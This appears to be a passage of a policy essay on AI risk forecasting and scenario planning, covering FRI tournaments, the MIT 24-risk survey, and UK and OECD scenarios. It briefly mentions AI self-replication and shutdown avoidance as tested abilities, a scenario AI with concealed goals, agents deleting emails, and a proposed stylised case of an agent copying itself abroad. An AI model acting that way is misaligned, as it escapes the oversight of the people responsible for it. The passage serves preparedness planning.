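The geometric mean of odds treats a move from 0.1% to 1% as about the same size as a move from 1% to 9%, because both multiply the odds by about ten. Another advantage is that if new evidence doubles every expert's odds, it doubles the combined odds too. The method's weakness is that one expert who gives a very low probability can greatly lower the combined estimate, and a single estimate of exactly zero makes it zero.

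Some organisers instead give more weight to panellists who did well on the practice questions. This is sensible when those questions resemble the real one, as they can for volcanoes or the reliability of pumps, but there is no set of past AI catastrophes from which to write similar questions.

A government that had agreed to act at 5% would act on the mean of these estimates but not on either of the other two figures. The organisers should therefore choose the rule for combining the estimates before they see them, so that they can't pick a rule for the result it gives.

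### A tournament, a panel and a pilot

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the best-known exercise on catastrophic risk, a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. Domain experts and superforecasters estimated risks up to 2100 and tried to persuade each other. The superforecasters were generalists with unusually accurate records on questions that looked no more than about two years ahead. Because nobody could yet score a forecast about 2100, the organisers paid bonuses for persuasive reasoning and for correctly predicting what other participants would say.

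The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and the figures cover all causes. The groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI. Only 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes when the Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, and all 38 were short-range.

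The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026 it asked them when an AI system would be able to outperform nine out of ten professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

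Those years are easy to misquote because panellists gave them on the assumption that the milestone would arrive before 2100. Both groups gave that a median probability of 80%, so multiplying the experts' conditional probabilities by 0.8 gives their rough overall chances.

| Milestone reached by | If it arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

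Overall, the experts gave the milestone a 50% chance of being reached by the late 2050s. It counts as reached when more than half of the panel agrees that it has been, so forecasters have to predict their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology.

A smaller pilot study has reached a wider audience through the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. According to the report, AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that AI progress would speed up dramatically in the next few years. METR ran the pilot with the Institute. The exact question (METR, 2025) was whether "effective compute" would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines the amount of computing with the quality of the algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power, and better algorithms halve the computing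 needed for a given result, effective compute has grown fourfold.

The pilot had eight experts and ten superforecasters. The median of eight estimates is halfway between the fourth and fifth when ranked, so without either of those two experts, a different number might have gone to the roughly 30 governments behind the Safety Report. METR calls the results only suggestive and warns that some of the figures are fragile because participants' estimates differed by several orders of magnitude.

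When the forecasters imagined AI outperforming human researchers on month-long projects, the superforecasters' median probability of acceleration rose from 8% to 18%, while the experts' hardly moved, from 20% to 20.5%. The two groups then nearly agreed on how likely acceleration was, but they still disagreed widely about its consequences. The median expert gave each of four extreme events, such as a COVID-level disaster or a halving of world energy use within a year, a probability above 18%, while the median superforecaster gave each less than 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration did not close that gap.

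### Ranking 24 risks

Governments also need to know which AI risks to deal with first. To help answer this, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks. For each risk, the experts spread their probability over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming that nobody adds AI-specific safeguards, then assuming that governments and companies adopt practical, cost-effective ones.

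Without new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. With new safeguards, all 24 risks stayed above 5%, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. The table shows the four risks that ranked highest without new safeguards, using figures from the full paper, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026).

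| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |

The order of the risks means very little, because three tie on severity, the intervals overlap, and a ranking by chance of catastrophe would put competitive dynamics last of the four. The categories also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under dangerous capabilities or under weapons, so adding up the percentages would be misleading.

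"Catastrophic" also covers more than most readers will assume. It could mean over a million deaths, over $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm on the scale of a collapse of democratic norms. A bad enough software failure could reach the $100 billion threshold without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds may not be equivalent, and that small changes to them could move a risk above or below 10%.

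The 272 experts' figures also look high beside another panel's. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. The panel put the chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031 at one in four, which implies about a 16% chance by 2031. The 272 experts gave 21.5% to an event that could be 20,000 times deadlier. Some of the discrepancy comes from method, because the 272 experts assumed no new safeguards and could count intangible harms, and their figures are means, which a few very high answers can raise. Even so, anyone quoting one study should probably look at the other first.

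The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report*, which gets far more press coverage than either, avoids these problems by giving no probabilities. For the 2026 edition, more than 1,300 people from business, government, universities and elsewhere rated how severe they expected each of 33 risks to be over two years and over ten. Adverse outcomes of AI ranked 30th on the two-year list and 5th on the ten-year list.

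Such a ranking is a quick and fairly cheap way to learn what influential people worry about, and the jump from 30th to 5th shows that they see AI as a problem for later. But a rank only compares AI with the other risks on the list, so AI could rise because people have become more afraid of it or less afraid of inflation. Fifth place could correspond to a 1% or a 50% chance of disaster, so a finance ministry cannot use it in a cost estimate. The 272 experts' percentages are shaky, but later events could at least prove them wrong, which is not possible with a rank.

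### Why the groups stay apart

Few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds, despite four months of argument and cash prizes. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why by bringing together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worrier 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a collapse with no recovery, by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worriers' fell from 25% to 20%. The debate caused little of this small change. Three of the six worriers who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

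Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. The groups also had fairly similar expectations about what would happen by 2030. The participants searched for questions that would be settled by then and whose answers would bring the groups closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

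The worriers and sceptics differed more over the long run. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would exceed human performance in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the worriers' median date for AI displacing people as the main force deciding what happens in the world was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, that AI would do severe harm to humanity over the next thousand years. Much of their disagreement about the danger of AI is therefore about how soon the harm might come.

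The disagreement reflected different starting assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worriers started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The worriers were also more willing to trust an argument with many logical steps.

Groups that start this far apart can still disagree widely after agreeing on a lot of evidence. Suppose both agree that some test result is five times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Each multiplies its odds of catastrophe by five, so someone at 25% goes to about 63% and someone at 0.1% goes to 0.5%. The gap between them grows from 25 percentage points to 62, even though they agree about the evidence. To reach 25%, the sceptic would need evidence more than 300 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't.

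In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) offer a less flattering explanation. They think participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely the longer it would be before a wrong forecast could embarrass them. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. The overestimate does suggest a bias. The difference between short-run and long-run forecasts is weaker evidence, since anyone who sincerely thinks the danger lies after 2030 would also make moderate forecasts for 2030 and extreme ones for 2100.

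A report can help by separating the kinds of disagreement among experts. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts arguments about AI risk into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. A panel's organisers can fix a definitional disagreement by rewriting the question, and can sometimes settle a factual one by looking up the answer. More work on the probabilities won't resolve a moral disagreement.

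### Who gets asked

An old survey shows how much the choice of panel matters. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), which reports answers from around 2012 and 2013, asked four groups how likely it was that, if human-level AI existed, far more capable machines would follow within 30 years. The median answer was 90% among people at conferences on artificial general intelligence and 50% among the most-cited researchers in the field, and a newspaper could have reported either figure as the view of the experts.

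The 2022 tournament had a similar problem. About 42% of its experts, and 9% of its superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people work on reducing AI risk. According to readers' comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, roughly half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One commenter suggested that experts willing to spend months debating the end of the world with strangers are unusually open to strange ideas, and so more likely to accept arguments for high risk, but nobody has tested this.

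Superforecasters have biases too. They earned the title on questions about the next couple of years, where predicting little change usually works well. They probably carry some of that habit over to questions about 2100, where it might make their forecasts less accurate.

The study of 24 risks drew on a broader group, including people from government safety institutes, banks and universities in several countries. Many of the panellists are also co-authors of the paper. Offering co-authorship helps to recruit busy people, but it appeals most to those who already want their names on a warning about AI. Panel organisers can reduce this selection bias by inviting people at random from a published list, such as a large conference's list of authors, and reporting how many accepted.

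### How the wording moves the answer

In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of all jobs was 2116. A job is largely a collection of tasks, so the difference in meaning can't easily explain the 69-year gap. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues write in a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), that differences in framing can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. The 2023 survey's date for outperforming people at every task was 13 years earlier than the 2022 survey's, and a careless change of wording between the two could have produced a shift that large even if opinions had stayed the same.

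Organisers can also misread their own question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict what share of the panel would eventually judge AI progress to have been slow, moderate or rapid, then reported the answers as the probability of each outcome. But a forecaster who is certain that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 30%, even if she thinks there is no chance that most of them will. The Institute had to revise its report in 2025 after readers noticed the error.

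The largest effect came from a survey of the public that accompanied the 2022 tournament. People who gave the chance of human extinction as odds, such as 1 in 10,000, produced estimates about a million times lower than people who gave percentages. A percentage scale encourages answers between 1 and 99. The odds version seems to have included examples of very unlikely events, which may also have lowered answers, so it is unclear which version better reflected what people believed. An Institute employee, commenting personally, thought that experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would change their estimates by a factor of a thousand.

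### Very small probabilities

People get little practice with very small probabilities, and forecasting competitions hardly reward skill at them. Competitions usually use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true chance of 0.1%, a forecaster who says 1% is wrong by a factor of ten, but this worsens her expected score by only 0.009², or about 0.00008. Saying 50% when the true chance is 60% worsens it by 0.1², or 0.01, which is more than 100 times as much.

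*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives a more striking example, with 50 questions that are coin-flips and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who just states those chances gets a Brier score of about 0.149 (lower is better). One who foresees every rare event perfectly, but still guesses on the coin-flips, scores 0.125. Another forecaster could do about as well by learning to sort the coin-flips into events with a 28% chance and events with a 72% chance, without learning anything more about the rare events. Superforecasters have therefore shown that they can tell 30% from 70%, but not that they can tell 0.1% from 1%, which is roughly the skill needed for questions about extinction.

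A very low figure can be misleading even when the calculation behind it looks sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that such a figure is only the probability if the argument for it is correct. The full probability is:

P(disaster) = P(disaster, if the argument holds) × P(it holds) + P(disaster, if it fails) × P(it fails)

For example, suppose an engineer calculates that a system has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that she has made a serious mistake, in which case the risk would be 1%. The total risk is then about 11 in a million. Nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake, so checking her work would do more good than refining the calculation. Ord and colleagues applied this reasoning to the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, which was based on the laws of physics. An expert's feeling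 that AI has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction deserves much less trust.

Organisers can make the task easier by asking for comparisons, such as whether the event is more or less likely than a given person dying in a car crash that year. They can also ask half of the panel for percentages and the other half for odds. If the two halves' answers differ by a factor of 50, the estimates are too unreliable to publish.

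### Whether to publish the numbers

The best reason to publish experts' probabilities is that words can hide disagreement. An expert who puts the risk at 0.1% and one who puts it at 25% can both sign a statement that AI poses a serious risk, and a minister who reads it won't know that their estimates differ by a factor of 250.

A rough probability can also be enough to make a decision. Suppose a safeguard costs £50 million and would cut the chance of a £20 billion disaster by a tenth. It pays for itself if that chance is above 2.5%, so a minister doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 5% or 20%, and experts who disagree within that range don't need to settle it first. If the disaster is large enough, sceptics and more worried experts may want the same precautions. In the 2023 study, one of the sceptics wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

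However, people tend to repeat numbers without their conditions. "Experts expect it by 2050" is shorter than a sentence that mentions an 80% chance and the panel's vote, and "20%" doesn't show that the estimate came from eight people. A published figure also influences the next panel, whose members will have read it. RAND's 2024 assessment for the US government avoided both problems by giving no probability for AI.

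Sarma and colleagues make the more practical objection that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still does not know whether her actions would affect it. They would rather use forecasts to decide which futures to prepare for, much as defence planners prepare for an invasion without first agreeing on its probability. They also suggest asking how forecasts change under different policies.

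The study of 24 risks did a simple version of this. Experts estimated that practical safeguards would bring 13 of the 18 most threatening risks below a 10% chance of catastrophe. The comparison between risks with and without safeguards is easier to defend than any single percentage, because the same people made both sets of estimates on the same scale, and a tendency to overstate risk would affect both. It also gives governments safeguards they could adopt.

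On balance, it is better to publish experts' probabilities, provided that the question's wording, the panel's size and how its members were chosen appear next to the number. If a panel splits into two camps, with half its members near 0.1% and the other half near 25%, the mean is about 12.5%, which nobody on the panel believes. The report should then give both groups' estimates and reasons, and leave out the average.

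## Building scenarios when probabilities are disputed

If half of a panel puts a risk near 0.1% and the other half near 25%, a government can still work out what it would do in the futures each half has in mind. Scenario planners describe a few contrasting futures in enough detail to plan for, then look for policies that work tolerably well in all of them.

### How planners build a set

The UK Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, built its first set of AI scenarios in 2023. Its staff began by choosing five critical uncertainties, meaning factors that strongly affect the outcome and are hard to predict. These were capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. For each, they defined two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 combinations.

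The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes how staff narrowed the possible scenarios to five. They compared each outcome with every other and discarded the combinations that were incoherent or implausible. Experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative among the remaining thirteen, and the staff wrote a narrative for each. The report also presents a second set of scenarios, which departments are meant to test their policies against.

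Deciding which combinations of outcomes to discard takes most of the judgement. The think tank CFG, which built its own AI scenarios, started with 25 factors and cut them to nine yes-or-no questions, giving 512 combinations. Ruling out one pair of answers removes a quarter of them, or 128. CFG ruled out an AI arms race between the US and China without AI that speeds up AI research, arguing that governments would not otherwise make AI a national security priority. That is debatable, since governments have raced to build many weapons that could not improve themselves.

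CFG also discarded futures in which one developer leads the world by at least a year, the US leads China by less than a year, and no treaty exists. The first two conditions contradict each other only if the leading developer is American, so this check removed every future in which China takes a clear lead without a treaty. This seems unintended, and readers can spot it only because CFG published its reasons.

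In its third cut, CFG left out futures with powerful downloadable models and no large-scale misuse. It did so because it thought policymakers would learn more from futures with such misuse, not because of plausibility. That is a fair choice, as long as nobody treats the share of bad futures in the set as a probability.

### What "robust" means

An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that the resulting preparations did not allow for a disease that people could pass on without symptoms, so they worked badly against COVID-19. A policy is robust if it gives acceptable results across many futures, including ones its designers thought unlikely.

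Suppose a health ministry is deciding who should read emergency scans overnight. It could keep a radiologist on duty at every hospital, rely on AI alone, or use AI with a regional team of radiologists on call. The ministry tests the options against three of the UK's current scenarios. In Slow Burn, AI improves slowly and still needs people to step in. In Open Frontier, progress is also slow, but powerful models are available to everyone and cyberattacks often disrupt essential services. In Augmented Growth, AI is reliable and mostly secure. The table gives invented yearly savings, in millions of pounds, compared with today.

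| Option | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist at every hospital | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| AI alone | −20 | −80 | 60 | 80 |
| AI with a regional team | −5 | −10 | 40 | 20 |

AI alone loses money in Slow Burn because it misses some diagnoses. It loses much more in Open Frontier, where an attack can disable it on a night when no radiologist is working. Regret is the difference between an option's result and the best result available in the same scenario. The regional team's regret is 5 in Slow Burn, 10 in Open Frontier and 20 in Augmented Growth.

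The regional team is not the best option in any of the three scenarios, so a ministry that planned for only one forecast would never choose it. But it is never more than £20 million worse than the best, which makes it the most robust of the three options. The ministry can also use the test to improve it. For example, if the team loses money in Open Frontier because it receives scans over the network that attackers disable, the ministry can price a separate connection.

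The choice of scenarios can decide the result. Without Open Frontier, the largest regret for AI alone falls to 20, the same as for the regional team. When the UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the official set, it assumed AI would be highly capable, kept Augmented Growth and two other scenarios, and dropped Slow Burn and Open Frontier, according to the Government Office for Science. That selection makes sense for studying the pressures that strong AI would put on a health service, but it would be a poor test of a plan to employ fewer radiologists.

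Mengesha and colleagues propose using scenarios to compare capabilities across a whole government. They sort AI crises into four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, give eight scenarios per class. They then ask which of 65 government capabilities would help in each scenario. In a pilot covering 13 capabilities, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most decision rules. But when the researchers counted only measures that would stop a crisis outright, mobilising institutions qualified in just 4% of scenarios, while containing an AI system already in use did so in 32%. A capability that helps in many scenarios may therefore rarely be enough to stop a crisis. The researchers rated the capabilities themselves, with at most two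 ratings for each, so the pilot demonstrates the method but doesn't establish which capabilities governments should prioritise.

### Four futures from the OECD, five from Britain

In February 2026 the OECD published *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper with four scenarios for 2030, distinguished only by how fast AI capabilities improve. Hobbs and colleagues reviewed research available up to October 2025, interviewed nine experts and extended several trends in test results, including METR's.

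| Scenario | Assumption about the length of software tasks AI can complete | Length by mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | It doubles once more, then stops | 4 hours |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days |
| Progress Continues | It doubles every seven months | 24 days |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Over a month |

A "day" in these lengths must mean 24 hours of human labour, not a working day, for the paper's calculations to work. For example, the paper doubles 741 minutes to get "1 day" for science questions. The 24 days are therefore about 576 hours, or nearly three and a half months of full-time work.

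The OECD paper pairs each of its four scenarios with a historical parallel. Airliners stopped getting faster around 1960, the discovery of antibiotics slowed once researchers had found the easy ones, computer chips kept improving for five decades, and the cost of reading DNA fell faster and faster. These parallels show that all four patterns have happened before. The paper also scores AI from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, from language to handling objects, and describes variants such as "Forgetful AI", which reasons well but cannot retain what it learns.

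The UK scenarios followed in June 2026. The Government Office for Science separates them by six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
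| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are rough judgements. Slow Burn has a 3 for access in its narrative, for example, and a 2 in an annex.

The OECD's single question, about the speed of AI progress, does not distinguish Augmented Growth from Transformation Economy. AI is equally capable in both, so both would count as Progress Continues. In Augmented Growth, companies use AI to produce more, unemployment stays stable and real wages rise. In Transformation Economy, two US companies dominate the market, British unemployment reaches recession levels and only half of displaced workers find new jobs. An employment minister would care much more about that difference than about the speed of AI progress. The OECD set is better for questions about the technology itself, and its numbers make it easier to check.

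Both sets of scenarios leave out probabilities. The UK narratives also assume no new action by the UK government, so that departments can add a policy and see what changes. Each ends with a few paragraphs on the outlook to 2040. These outlooks are among the few official attempts to describe AI's effects beyond 2030.

The UK office revised its first set of scenarios, which it had built in 2023 but published only in April 2025. It separated job displacement from adoption, because a technology can spread widely without replacing many workers. "AI Disappoints" became "Slow Burn", since the staff no longer thought AI likely to disappoint conclusively. They also merged two scenarios about dangerous advanced AI into "Take-Off", which made room for "Augmented Growth", a scenario added to balance the risks with more opportunities.

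The biggest change in the scores was in the most extreme scenario, where security fell from 4 to 1. In the new version, the leading AI system has concealed goals and controls critical systems. Other changes are harder to interpret because the scale changes between versions. A capability score of 1 means the least progress that seemed plausible at the time of writing, and it still describes AI much more capable than that of 2026. Open Frontier's fall from 3 to 1 therefore does not mean that the office now expects weaker AI.

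### What events have already ruled out

The OECD's Progress Stalls scenario was out of date before it was published, at least on software tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that METR had already put the model's task length at 4 hours 49 minutes, slightly above the scenario's level for 2030. Even the low end of METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 is above that level. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported a later estimate of roughly 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, with a warning about noise. Bengio and colleagues drew on the OECD scenarios for their February report, so governments were reading about a possible plateau at a level that AI had already passed.

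The other scenario names have become less accurate too. If Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks in February 2026, task length would only have to double every nine months to reach the 576 hours of Progress Continues by mid-2030. That is slower than the seven-month doubling the scenario is supposed to continue. At the pace METR has measured since 2023, AI would reach 576 hours in early 2028. A minister who hears that "progress continues" needs to know which trend the speaker means.

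The UK's Slow Burn scenario also looks unlikely. In it, AI progress slows from 2028, and AI in 2030 can complete software tasks that take an expert days. By June 2026, METR had already found agents doing this when progress on the task was easy to verify. For the scenario to hold, AI capabilities would have to improve very little over the next two years. Its worst examples of misbehaving agents delete emails or documents, or are hijacked by attackers, which is milder than this summer's breach of Hugging Face.

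Dropping the slow scenarios altogether would be a mistake. If Naam is right that agents do far worse on real work than on benchmarks, adoption could still be cautious and growth could barely change, as in Slow Burn, even with systems much more capable than that scenario describes. The office could keep Slow Burn's economic assumptions and raise its capability score. Nothing so far rules out Take-Off, whose main events start in 2029.

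### Twenty-six chronic risks

The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* of July 2025 applies scenario methods to a much wider range of problems. It groups 26 risks into seven themes: security, technology, geopolitics, the environment, society, biosecurity and the economy. Every risk has an entry except end-to-end encryption, which is listed with a note that the analysis is under review.

The four-page AI entry covers biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, cyberattacks, job losses and a shrinking tax base. It links AI to five other chronic risks and two acute ones, including a chemical or biological attack. The two longer-term uncertainties it names are how many jobs AI will displace and whether countries will enter an arms race. It does not mention AI escaping human control. Less than a year later, the Government Office for Science, which helped write the analysis, made that risk the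 centre of Take-Off.

The analysis sets aside probabilities because chronic risks are lasting and affect whole systems. That reasoning suits antimicrobial resistance better than AI, which can also cause sudden disasters. The UK assesses sudden events separately, but according to Mengesha and colleagues, that assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away or with a yearly chance below 1 in 100,000. Both documents could therefore omit a sudden AI disaster in 2032, because the analysis covers chronic risks and the assessment excludes emerging risks that far ahead.

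The most practical part is an exercise for organisations. A group picks several of the risks, perhaps at random, and writes short stories about how they might combine. In the government's example, AI-designed ransomware spreads while companies cannot hire enough people to defend against it. The group keeps the most challenging story and works out its consequences after one year, two to three years, three to five years, and five to 20 years. Finally, it lists what to change, what to continue and what to close down, and chooses three priorities.

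Picking risks at random is a good way to stop people from choosing the ones they already worry about. But 25 risks can form 2,300 groups of three, so one workshop covers a tiny fraction of them. The last step also treats years five to 20 as a single period. A school that lost its entry-level graduate jobs in year six would need a different plan from one that lost them in year 19.

### Should scenarios have probabilities?

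Climate scientists have argued for 25 years about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 emissions scenarios without saying which were more likely. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that to combat global warming, we must first assess how likely it is. Risk depends on both the probability of an outcome and its consequences, and a minister who is told only the consequences has to guess the probability.

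Many readers will guess that all the scenarios in a report are equally likely, so the probability they give each one will depend on how many there are. They would give take-off a 25% chance after reading the OECD's four scenarios and a 20% chance after reading Britain's five. They would put the chance that progress at least slows down at 50% and 40% respectively, though neither organisation intended any of these figures.

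Two months later, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), who had worked on the IPCC scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess which is most likely. It makes sense to treat emissions differently from the weather, because emissions depend on what governments decide, and some governments will decide after reading the report. A probability for high emissions is therefore partly a prediction about whether governments will act on the report's warning, and the same is true of a probability for an AI arms race.

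Later events mostly support Schneider. A very high emissions pathway, known as RCP8.5 and later SSP5-8.5, came into wide use in the 2010s. Many studies called it "business as usual", and readers took it as a forecast of a world without further climate policy. By 2021 the IPCC said its likelihood was "considered low in light of recent developments in the energy sector", in a passage quoted by *Impacts and risks of "realistic" global warming projections for the 21st century* (2024). Existing policies pointed to emissions closer to the intermediate pathway. The IPCC's central estimates for the two pathways are 1.7°C apart by the end of the century, so the wrong label could lead readers to expect that much more warming.

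Researchers had a scientific reason to use the highest pathway, because strong warming produces large changes that are easier to tell apart from natural variability. But habit increased its influence. Many of the large sets of repeated model runs cover only that pathway, according to *The role of internal variability in global climate projections of extreme events* (2022), so anyone who needed that data had to use an unlikely future. This concentrated research on one outcome, although Grubler and Nakicenovic had wanted research on all of them.

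The latest scenario set, made for the IPCC's seventh assessment, is partly a response to this. It has seven emission pathways. The descriptions below of the four lowest follow Harris's *The Carbon Dioxide Removal implications of the new CMIP7 future emission scenarios*.

| Pathway | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| High | Emissions rise after a deep break from current trends |
| High-to-Low | Emissions start high, then fall steeply |
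| Medium | Current policies continue |
| Medium-to-Low | Medium until 2050, then a push for net-zero carbon dioxide by 2100 |
| Low | Cuts aimed at 2°C in 2100 |
| Very Low | Rapid cuts aimed at 1.5°C in 2100, after slightly exceeding it |
| Low-to-Negative | As Low, then enough carbon removal to return to 1.5°C by 2100, after exceeding it by more |

*GCMagicc v1* (2026), which describes a fast climate model, gives a range of 1.2°C to 4.2°C of warming by the end of the century for the new climate scenarios, compared with 1.2°C to 6.1°C for the previous set. But even the lowest pathway now passes 1.5°C at some point, according to *Scenarios for CMIP7* by IAMC, a consortium of climate modellers.

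None of the seven CMIP7 scenarios has a probability, but their makers have done more to prevent misreading. MatthewDahlhausen (2026) notes in *CMIP7 emissions scenarios out for IPCC AR7* that the set has no "baseline". The scenarios assume more climate policy than today, less, or the same amount. Current policy leads to about 2.9°C of warming. Pielke, a long-standing critic of how researchers used the old pathway, points out that the new High scenario is meant for exploring extremes, not as a reference case.

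AI reports could easily copy this. Hobbs and colleagues came close: they gave no probabilities, but mentioned near the end that the experts they consulted mostly expected an outcome between the "Progress Slows" and "Progress Continues" scenarios. A busy reader needs that sentence beside the scenarios, with the date the experts gave their view.

### A borehole in ten thousand years

Nuclear waste planners have to look much further ahead than anyone else in government. The US licensed a repository in New Mexico on the basis of a 10,000-year safety case. After a court rejected a shorter period for Yucca Mountain in Nevada, which never opened, regulators extended it to a million years. Geologists can predict a fair amount about how rock and water will behave over such periods, but nobody can predict who will live near the sites, what language they will speak or whether they will drill for water.

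A borehole could bypass all the rock and metal meant to contain buried nuclear waste. In 1995 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that there was no scientific basis for estimating the probability of human intrusion in the distant future. It recommended that regulators specify one typical intrusion and require a calculation of its consequences.

The rules for Yucca Mountain describe a crew looking for groundwater with present-day equipment. The crew drills through a decayed waste container to the water below without noticing, and leaves the hole badly sealed. The applicant must calculate the radiation dose to someone living nearby, with the diet and habits of today's residents. The rules for the New Mexico site work similarly. They allow for changes in climate and geology over 10,000 years but assume that society and drilling methods stay as they are today. Sweden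 also requires calculations for human intrusion, and keeps them separate from the repository's total risk.

Regulators prescribe a stylised case in which people in the year 9000 live like Nevadans of today, although nobody believes they will. If applicants could choose the future society, they would choose one with excellent records and no interest in drilling, while opponents would describe one that forgets everything and drills constantly. No hearing could decide between them. With a fixed case, everyone can assess how well the repository would perform if someone did break into it.

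Reports on AI could use a simplified scenario for loss of control. A regulator might specify that an AI agent copies itself to rented computers in another country, that its developer notices after seven days, and that the agent is as capable as the best system on the market. Each government would then work out who could find the copies, who had the legal power to shut them down, and how long hospitals could run without the systems the agent had entered. Governments could do this without agreeing on how likely the escape was. If the estimated time to find and shut down the copies fell from nine days one year to four the next, the public could see an improvement.

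The comparison with buried radioactive waste is limited because AI systems are becoming more capable, and some have tried to get around the controls on them. The waste becomes less radioactive with time, and a driller who hits it by accident is not trying to defeat the repository's design. A case fixed in 2026 would soon be too easy, so the regulator would need to update the agent's abilities every year and rerun the old case for comparison. Governments and companies would also prepare for the published case at the expense of others. The regulator could check for this with an unannounced second case that changes each year.

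A stylised case works best for sudden events. It would help little with a slow loss of jobs or skills, because society's response cannot be held fixed and is most of what a government wants to know.

### What a minister can do with a wide range

Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the evidence cannot rule out any of their four scenarios, which range from AI stalling to AI outperforming everyone by 2030. They do not test any policies. On its own, their conclusion is not much more useful to a minister than being told that anything could happen.

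The range becomes useful when the minister has a decision to make. Take the overnight scans again, and assume that Slow Burn and Open Frontier are equally likely. If p is the chance of Augmented Growth, the expected yearly savings in millions of pounds are:

AI alone: 60p − 50(1 − p)

AI with a regional team: 40p − 7.5(1 − p)

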